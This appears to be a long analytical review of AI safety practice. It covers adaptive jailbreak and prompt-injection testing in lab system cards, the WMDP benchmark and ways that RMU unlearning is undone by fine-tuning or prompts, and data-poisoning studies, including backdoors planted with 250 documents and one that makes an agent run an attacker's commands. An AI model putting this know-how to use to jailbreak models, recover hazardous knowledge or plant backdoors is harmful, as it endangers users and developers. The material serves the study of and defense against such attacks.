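Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the results of adaptive attacks in three kinds of work. The figures below show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack against models with thinking turned on.

| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
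|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The card also gives the share of individual attempts that succeeded. In coding, only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27, so the successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios. Users care how often a random attack works, while a determined attacker cares whether any attack will, so a developer needs to report both numbers.

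Anthropic says these tests favor the attacker, who gets many attempts and can practice on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how a company has set up its AI agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. But the coding test also favors the newer model, Opus 5. Anthropic tested it with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practiced on earlier models. An attacker that had practiced on Opus 5 might do better.

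Anthropic tests jailbreaks separately, and in its internal test of the cybersecurity safeguards, the attacker is a helpful-only language model instructed to behave like a human red-teamer. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, detect when the safeguards block it, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check then determines whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as copying data out of a simulated network. This avoids the grading problem in the 2025 prototype, in which long and vague answers could earn points. Anthropic reports that attackers rarely succeeded against Opus 5.

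Outside companies tested the same safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a technique that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts at each task and also completed none. These efforts were modest compared with the thousands of hours spent in the 2025 tests.

An independent study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), supports the emphasis on adaptive testing. It tested two Claude models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's responses.

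Developers also have to decide which successful jailbreaks matter. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating a jailbreak's severity, based on how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Published criteria should make such disputes easier to settle, although a company that applies its own scale still has an interest in a low rating.

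### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, running classifiers around it, and later reviewing usage to detect and stop abuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used "intensive automated red-teaming" to find universal jailbreaks and improved its safeguards against them. It then put more effort into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

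That is a large improvement, but the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI chose its own attacks and counted refusals. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* noted a similar mismatch between the companies' earlier system cards, in which Anthropic reported results over 200 attempts and OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

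In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it reruns jailbreaks from previous testing periods to make sure they no longer work, then uses its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. The new search is needed because rerunning old jailbreaks can only show whether known weaknesses have come back.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, proposes several defenses against misuse, including monitoring, access restrictions and safety measures within the model. Like OpenAI's and Anthropic's defenses, the plan doesn't rely on refusals alone.

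Government testers have seen progress across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of request. The institute had still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity questions OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

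### Did the GCG paper matter more than manual jailbreaks?

One view is that the paper's lasting contribution was a standard for testing. Once a computer could generate new jailbreaks, a model's score on a fixed list of old ones was weak evidence of its safety. The paper's researchers also kept working on the problem. Their later work includes Nasr's 2025 paper and the paper behind Agent Red Teaming, a Gray Swan benchmark, which had Zou as first author. Anthropic used the benchmark in its system cards until Claude models did so well on it that it no longer distinguished between them.

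Gray Swan's replacement benchmark relies on attacks that transfer between models, the same effect that made GCG alarming. Participants in a red-teaming competition wrote attacks on frontier models, and Gray Swan and its partners kept 1,130 that tended to work on several models. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

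Manual jailbreaks arguably did more than automatically optimized ones to shape the defenses. Sharma and colleagues illustrate universal jailbreaks with "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode," two well-known prompting tricks, rather than GCG. None of the techniques Anthropic listed after its public challenge was an optimized suffix. GCG had also barely worked on Claude, so Anthropic had more reason to worry about people skilled at role-play and ciphers.

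The automated attackers that labs use today draw on both automated search and human red-teaming. Anthropic's internal attacker searches automatically and learns from failure, but it imitates a human red-teamer instead of using gradients. Shade combines automated search and reinforcement learning with ideas from people. Researchers were already using adaptive testing before 2023 to evaluate defenses for image classifiers.

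Manual jailbreaks probably had more influence than GCG on the safeguards labs built, while GCG probably had more influence on how labs test them. GCG's influence on testing is harder to prove because developers would have needed stronger tests anyway once people began bypassing safeguards by hand. Its clearest contribution was early quantitative evidence that attackers could automate jailbreaks and use them against models whose internals they could not access. Anthropic now reports adaptive testing in a system card, though the attackers in those tests no longer depend on GCG.

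## What became of the WMDP benchmark and of unlearning hazardous knowledge?

Developers adopted the WMDP benchmark but, as far as the public record shows, not the unlearning method that came with it. xAI and Meta report WMDP scores of around 90 percent for their models, far too high for models that have unlearned the material. Anthropic has instead tried removing hazardous text from its pretraining data, citing research on how hard it is to remove knowledge after training.

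### How the benchmark works

In 2024, developers' tests of hazardous capabilities were mostly private and covered a few specific scenarios, so outside researchers couldn't use them to compare ways of making models safer. Li and colleagues created WMDP as a test that anyone could run. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

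Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. WMDP's questions therefore cover proxies: research that precedes the dangerous work, topics close to it, and individual components of it. Someone who knows the dangerous material will usually know these things too, and a method that removes one kind of knowledge should remove much of the other. WMDP also excludes any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question.

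The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and it used them as a private test of whether the public questions track more dangerous knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions do track that knowledge, although it comes from one small model.

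Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They considered a low score more informative, since a model that lacks the basic knowledge probably can't help much with an attack.

### How RMU scrambles hazardous knowledge

The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text, but not ordinary text, disrupts its activations. For biology, the hazardous text came from research papers that the question writers had used, and for cybersecurity it came from GitHub. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers did not train on the WMDP questions themselves because they wanted to remove a whole area of knowledge, not just a list of answers.

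RMU minimizes a loss with two terms:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

forget term = average over hazardous tokens of ‖*a* − *c***u**‖²

retain term = average over ordinary tokens of ‖*a* − *a*₀‖²

Here *a* is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and *a*₀ is the original model's activations at that layer on the same text. **u** is a random unit vector that stays fixed during training. The constant *c* sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and α sets the weight on keeping activations on ordinary text unchanged.

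Suppose the layer has only two activations, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10. The target for every hazardous token is then (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) contributes 5² + 6² = 61 to the loss, so training pushes it toward the target. As hazardous tokens move toward the same point, later layers become less able to tell them apart. If an ordinary token's first activation drifts from 1 to 1.1, the retain term is 0.01 before it is multiplied by α. For Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the study, the researchers set α to 1,200, which makes the penalty 12.

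An earlier version of RMU tried to steer the model toward the activations of a novice. The researchers then found that the direction didn't matter and the benefit came from making the activations larger, so they switched to a random direction. RMU therefore makes the model's internal signals on virology hard for later layers to use, rather than giving the model a beginner's understanding of the subject.

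The method is also cheap. It changes only three layers, and the researchers tried runs of 150 to 500 batches of text.

### Accuracy before and after

The table shows the accuracy of three open-weight models before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing also scores 25 percent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
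| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

If a model can answer a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. By that formula, RMU reduced the share of biology questions Zephyr-7B could answer from about 52 percent to about 8 percent. Three earlier unlearning methods removed less knowledge from the same model and lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points, compared with 1 point for RMU.

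RMU damaged knowledge of neighboring subjects more than the MMLU average suggests. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology questions in MMLU fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about the level of guessing, and its score on computer security fell from 65 to 45 percent. College biology fell much less, from 68.1 to 63.2 percent. Li and colleagues explained that the method could not learn from Wikipedia text to distinguish hazardous virology from ordinary virology. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

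A developer would find this hard to accept in a product, because medical students ask about viruses and people who defend computer networks need to know how attacks work.

### Does the knowledge come back?

Early tests of the unlearned models were promising. Linear probes on their activations identified the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The researchers also ran GCG, the automated jailbreak search, on one question from each subject. It jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

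But Li and colleagues wrote that changing three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it." When they fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. They considered this outside the method's purpose, since a company that keeps its parameters private can apply unlearning just before it makes a model available.

Other researchers recovered the knowledge with much less training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which light retraining on a few unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had apparently removed. This is more damaging than the original fine-tuning result because unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. The survey also reports that intervening on a model's activations, without changing its parameters,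 brought biology accuracy back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. On this evidence, unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary refusal training.

These techniques require access to the model's internals or the ability to fine-tune it, but prompts alone can also expose hidden knowledge. *REBEL* (2026) used an automated prompt search to recover correct answers from models that several unlearning methods had brought close to chance on WMDP. Its success varied widely between methods. This matters to companies that keep their model weights private, because anyone with an account can send prompts.

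A low WMDP score is most useful as evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge. That evidence is good for an ordinary model but much weaker for one trained to score low.

### Newer unlearning methods

Researchers have responded with methods designed to make unlearning survive retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds its method, BECON, to negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make unwanted text less likely. NPO alone lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy to 26 percent, but retraining on just 60 samples of hazardous text raised it to 63 percent, almost exactly the level Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. With BECON added, accuracy after the same retraining was 36 percent.

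Another approach is to flatten the loss around the unlearned model. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the parameters is enough to undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains the model so that the unlearning survives even the most damaging small change. The survey reports that NPO with SAM matched a defense that needs far more compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found SAM's benefits inconsistent. Its own method, MCU, targets the minor components of a model's representations, which are the directions in which activations vary least. Adding MCU to RMU lowered accuracy on both biology and cybersecurity after retraining.

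Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, tried to fix what an unlearned model does when someone asks it a forbidden question. Methods that suppress particular answers leave the model free to put that probability anywhere else, so it may produce gibberish or make something up. Methods that detect the question and refuse leave the knowledge in place. Yang and colleagues combined deletion with refusal, using a quantity called free energy to tell whether the model has an answer ready:

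*E* = −log Σ exp(*z*ᵥ)

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *z*ᵥ is the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores to probabilities. The formula's temperature constant is set to 1 here. With a vocabulary of four tokens and scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the energy is about −8. If all four scores become 0 after unlearning, the energy rises to about −1.4. Training raises the energy on hazardous questions, and the system refuses to answer when the energy is high. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, the researchers report average gains over previous methods of 24.57 percent on a Llama model and 33.27 percent on a Qwen model.

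*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while the model is running and leaves its parameters unchanged. This lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, with a drop of less than 1 point on MMLU. The result is slightly better than RMU's, but anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the redirection. The method therefore makes sense only for models that a company hosts itself, where safeguard classifiers are a competing option.

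BECON's result is the most impressive of these under retraining, but 60 samples is a mild attack. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train on more data and try many learning rates. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models treated with several well-known unlearning methods and fine-tuned them on the full biology text at many learning rates. None of the methods prevented relearning.

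### Who reports WMDP scores

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, names WMDP among the benchmarks it uses. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives scores of 91 percent in biology, 90 percent in chemistry and 91 percent in cybersecurity. The human baselines were 61 percent in biology and 43 percent in chemistry.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) compares the company's model with competing models. The table adds xAI's figures and, for contrast, a model that has undergone RMU.

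| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Contemplating (Meta) | 90.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 88.7% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 90.1% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Not given | Not given | 90.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 86.8% | 82.0% | Not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 85.9% | 77.1% | Not given |
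| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 45.8% (RMU not applied) | 28.2% |

WMDP therefore counts as "reported in a system card" at xAI and Meta, but unlearning does not. In response to its results, xAI trained the model to refuse and added filters that block requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Meta relies on refusals, monitoring, and measures to deter people who keep trying to misuse the model.

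Meta also says that it doesn't disclose all of its safeguards, so its silence about unlearning is only weak evidence that it didn't use the method. The scores are stronger evidence, because the version of the model that users get still answered about 90 percent of the questions correctly in Meta's tests. Meta is also unlikely to have overlooked RMU, since the report's two contacts, Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue, were both leading authors on the WMDP paper.

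WMDP is now close to its ceiling. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 82.2 percent in biology but 55.3 percent in cybersecurity, which left room to measure progress. Leading models now differ by a few points, and anyone can download an open-weight model that does almost as well in biology.

A WMDP score is also a poor measure of what a model can do with its knowledge. Muse Spark, which Muse Spark Contemplating builds on, scored 89.8 percent on the cybersecurity questions, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. But on Cybench, where models complete hacking challenges, Muse Spark scored 65.4 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 percent, though Anthropic used only 37 of the 40 challenges. Li and colleagues had warned about this gap between knowledge and ability. Companies now report WMDP scores alongside results from harder tests, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment.

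### Why developers may prefer other safeguards

None of these companies has explained publicly why it doesn't use RMU, but the published results suggest several reasons. The method damages knowledge that legitimate users need, it can produce gibberish where a refusal would be clearer, and determined attackers can often undo it. A classifier can block a dangerous request while still leaving the model able to help a virologist.

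To address the first problem, Li and colleagues proposed that a company could give the public an unlearned model and give the original to vetted users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. Meta says it may explore a similar program offering dual-use capabilities to verified researchers, but it lists this under future work on refusals. A company that controls access through refusals doesn't need to maintain a second set of parameters.

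Open-weight models further weaken the case for unlearning. If a company removed hazardous knowledge from its own model, an attacker could get most of the same answers from Kimi K2.5. The company might still want to remove it, because a more capable model could do more with the same facts, but the benefit would be smaller than it looked in 2024.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of the training data. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes how the company used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from pretraining data, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that removing such knowledge after training is difficult, and that existing methods can struggle to do so without harming other capabilities. It cites two outside papers from 2024 as evidence against unlearning,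 one by Deeb and colleagues and one by Łucki and colleagues.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data should last longer than unlearning it, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover and an attacker would have to teach it the subject. Li and colleagues had worried that attackers would do this through fine-tuning, but experiments outside the frontier labs suggest that it is hard. Researchers pretrained models on unfiltered, weakly filtered and strongly filtered data, then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens to restore the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning, and filtering did not lower their average score on four general benchmarks.

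The large gap between the 300 million tokens and the 60 samples that undid NPO suggests that filtering makes an attacker's job much harder. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the models and tests were different.

Those experiments used a version of the WMDP biology questions in which a model must complete the answer without seeing the four options, so it cannot score points by ruling out implausible ones. WMDP may therefore remain useful for measuring whether a safeguard has removed knowledge, even though it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

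Filtering also removes harmless documents. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will remove 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Losing 1 percent of the corpus may not matter overall, but the wrongly removed documents will probably be mostly ordinary biology and chemistry, which look most like the hazardous material. RMU had the same problem separating hazardous knowledge from ordinary virology.

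A developer also has to choose the filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, and can fully correct a mistake only by pretraining again. Unlearning is much easier to apply to an existing model. A filtered model can still read hazardous information that a user pastes into the conversation or that it finds through a web search, so a developer would still need other safeguards.

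Based on Anthropic's post, filtering has reached at least the "studied at lab scale" level. Whatever filtering OpenAI and Google apply, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still answer most of WMDP's biology questions correctly. For Claude Opus 4.6, Meta reports only a cybersecurity score, which can't show whether a filter for weapons of mass destruction had any effect.

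## What did lab-scale experiments change in the understanding of data poisoning?

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several academic partners found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor in this experiment only made the models write gibberish. Later studies have produced conflicting results about which backdoors survive the rest of training.

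### From stop signs to web-scale data

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) of New York University built an image classifier for *BadNets*, an early backdoor study. It read street signs normally but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a special sticker on it. Ordinary tests would miss this, because their images don't include the sticker. The backdoor also survived retraining for another task, and the trigger still reduced the retrained network's accuracy by 25 percent on average.

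Language models are similarly exposed because developers fine-tune some of them on user-submitted examples. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model respond negatively to a chosen phrase, or produce useless output, across many tasks, and that larger models were more vulnerable.

Other researchers measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested shares from 1 to 10 percent but kept the total number of training examples fixed. The number of poisoned examples therefore rose with the percentage, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered.

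These studies assumed that an attacker could tamper with the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether that was realistic in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is published. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, calculated that for $60 it could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. It knew of no real attack of this kind. It warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted checks that detect changed content.

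Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, then poisoned pretraining itself. The researchers came from Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Meta and Google DeepMind, so this was only partly university work. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

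- a trigger that made the model write gibberish;
- a trigger that made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private information; and
- a general bias toward certain products or false claims, which needed no trigger.

The fourth attack, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack worked even with 0.001 percent of the data poisoned.

Every model in this study saw the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 percent always meant 100 million tokens. In practice, developers give larger models more data. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a 13-billion-parameter model 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

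### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows with the size of the training dataset. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained with each of three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

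The backdoor was the gibberish attack from Zhang's study. The researchers measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of a typical token, so it is 10 if each token has a 1-in-10 chance, and much higher for random text. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size.

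The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent of the data. If success depended on reaching that percentage, larger models would have needed many more documents, as the last column of the table shows.

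| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, training a bigger model on more text also made an attack harder. If the number of documents is fixed instead, the extra text gives no such protection, and it may come from more websites where an attacker can plant them.

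One possible explanation is that extra clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The timing of the attacks fits this account. In Anthropic's results for 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model began to produce gibberish about 75 percent of the way through training, after seeing around 190 of them. The 13-billion-parameter model began at 55 to 60 percent, after about 140 to 150.

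The study tested only three quantities, so it doesn't establish an exact threshold. The minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents and could vary somewhat with model size, so it is fair to call it "near-constant" but not to treat 250 as a fixed threshold.

The researchers also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, which makes it less likely that the main result applies only to backdoors that produce gibberish.

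The percentage of training data that is poisoned still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text increases when a share ε of its training tokens is corrupted. The increase roughly follows *C* × ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. If *a* = 1, doubling the share would double the increase. This is consistent with Souly's result, which concerned teaching a model one rare association rather than degrading all of its output.

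### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to the results shows how weak the effect was:

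success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Under the formula, a 50 percent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warned that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these figures are only illustrative.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public API. The language-switching backdoor succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They planted a backdoor for harmful requests in the same way, which suggests that whatever screening OpenAI had at the time did not stop them.

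The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In one test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, reducing the learning rate raised the number from 20 to 90. A developer therefore can't treat the number from one study as a safe limit for its own training.

*PoisonForge* (2026) supports the finding about model size. It fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters with 10 poisoned examples each, and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. However, those 10 examples always made up 1 percent of the dataset, so it did not test whether the number or the percentage mattered.

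### Which backdoors survive?

A backdoor in a pretrained model threatens users only if it survives the training that turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not run realistic post-training on the 72 models. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. When they trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared. The same training weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo but did not fully remove it.

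The largest model in the study was also far smaller than frontier models. Even Gopher, the DeepMind model in the 2022 goal misgeneralization paper, had more than 20 times as many parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, similarly says that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

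The most worrying evidence since then comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows program and several universities. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the commands at least once in 32 attempts.

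| Parameters | Trigger was ordinary text | Trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never ran the commands and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer running those tests would have seen no sign of a problem.

These figures don't show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as many tokens as Souly's 250 documents contained. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's 420,000. But working sometimes in up to 32 attempts is a much weaker result than 92.7 percent.

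Other studies found that clean training removes more of the poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and clean preference training deactivated it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues biased models of up to 1.3 billion parameters toward particular companies. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the larger ones kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite relationship with model size.

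The disagreement may come from what the clean training covers. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. The German exercise opposed its backdoor in the same way. Training an agent on ordinary computer tasks is unlikely to remove its response to a trigger that never appears in those tasks. This explanation fits the backdoor results, but none of these studies tested it. It also doesn't explain why Graf's larger models lost more of their bias.

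### Defenses and what developers say about them

Developers can defend against poisoning before, during or after training, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The most obvious approach is to filter the data before training. In Souly's experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have been enough to stop it. With 1,000 poisoned documents, the filter would have had to remove 900.

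Filters have trouble finding poison that looks like ordinary text. Wan and colleagues found that filtering gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones and tested several filters, including some that flagged the most unusual 2 percent of examples. Most of the filter configurations caught no poisoned examples, while choosing 2 percent at random would have caught about two. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defenses applied to the data, although mixing in clean data can weaken it.

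Ordinary data processing incidentally removes a lot of poison. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would reach a pretraining dataset. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9 percent of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those pages passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, which is much harder than putting 250 on the web. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the biased claims.

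*TraceGuard* (2026) filters datasets that combine text with other media, using an approach related to influence functions. It relies on the fact that poison only works if the model learns from it. It doesn't require training the model under attack, which matters when a training run is too expensive to repeat.

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It also says that attackers are limited mainly by whether they can get their text into the training data. These are reasonable arguments for publishing the study, but inspection only helps a developer who can recognize the poison, and the results on filters and on Hu's agents suggest that this is difficult.

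In its account of the study, Anthropic calls for defenses that work at scale but doesn't describe how it protects Claude's training data. The filter for weapons information that it tested, described in the previous section, looks for a dangerous subject, so it probably wouldn't catch a harmless-looking document that links a trigger to a response. On this evidence, data poisoning counts as "studied at lab scale" at Anthropic.

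### What the lab and the government institute added

The pretraining experiments in the 2025 study trained models from scratch instead of using Claude, but they still needed a lot of compute. Nine of the 72 runs trained a 13-billion-parameter model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so those nine runs took about 1.8 × 10²³ calculations. A typical academic researcher has access to four graphics processing units. If each sustained 400 trillion calculations per second, the nine runs would take about three and a half years.

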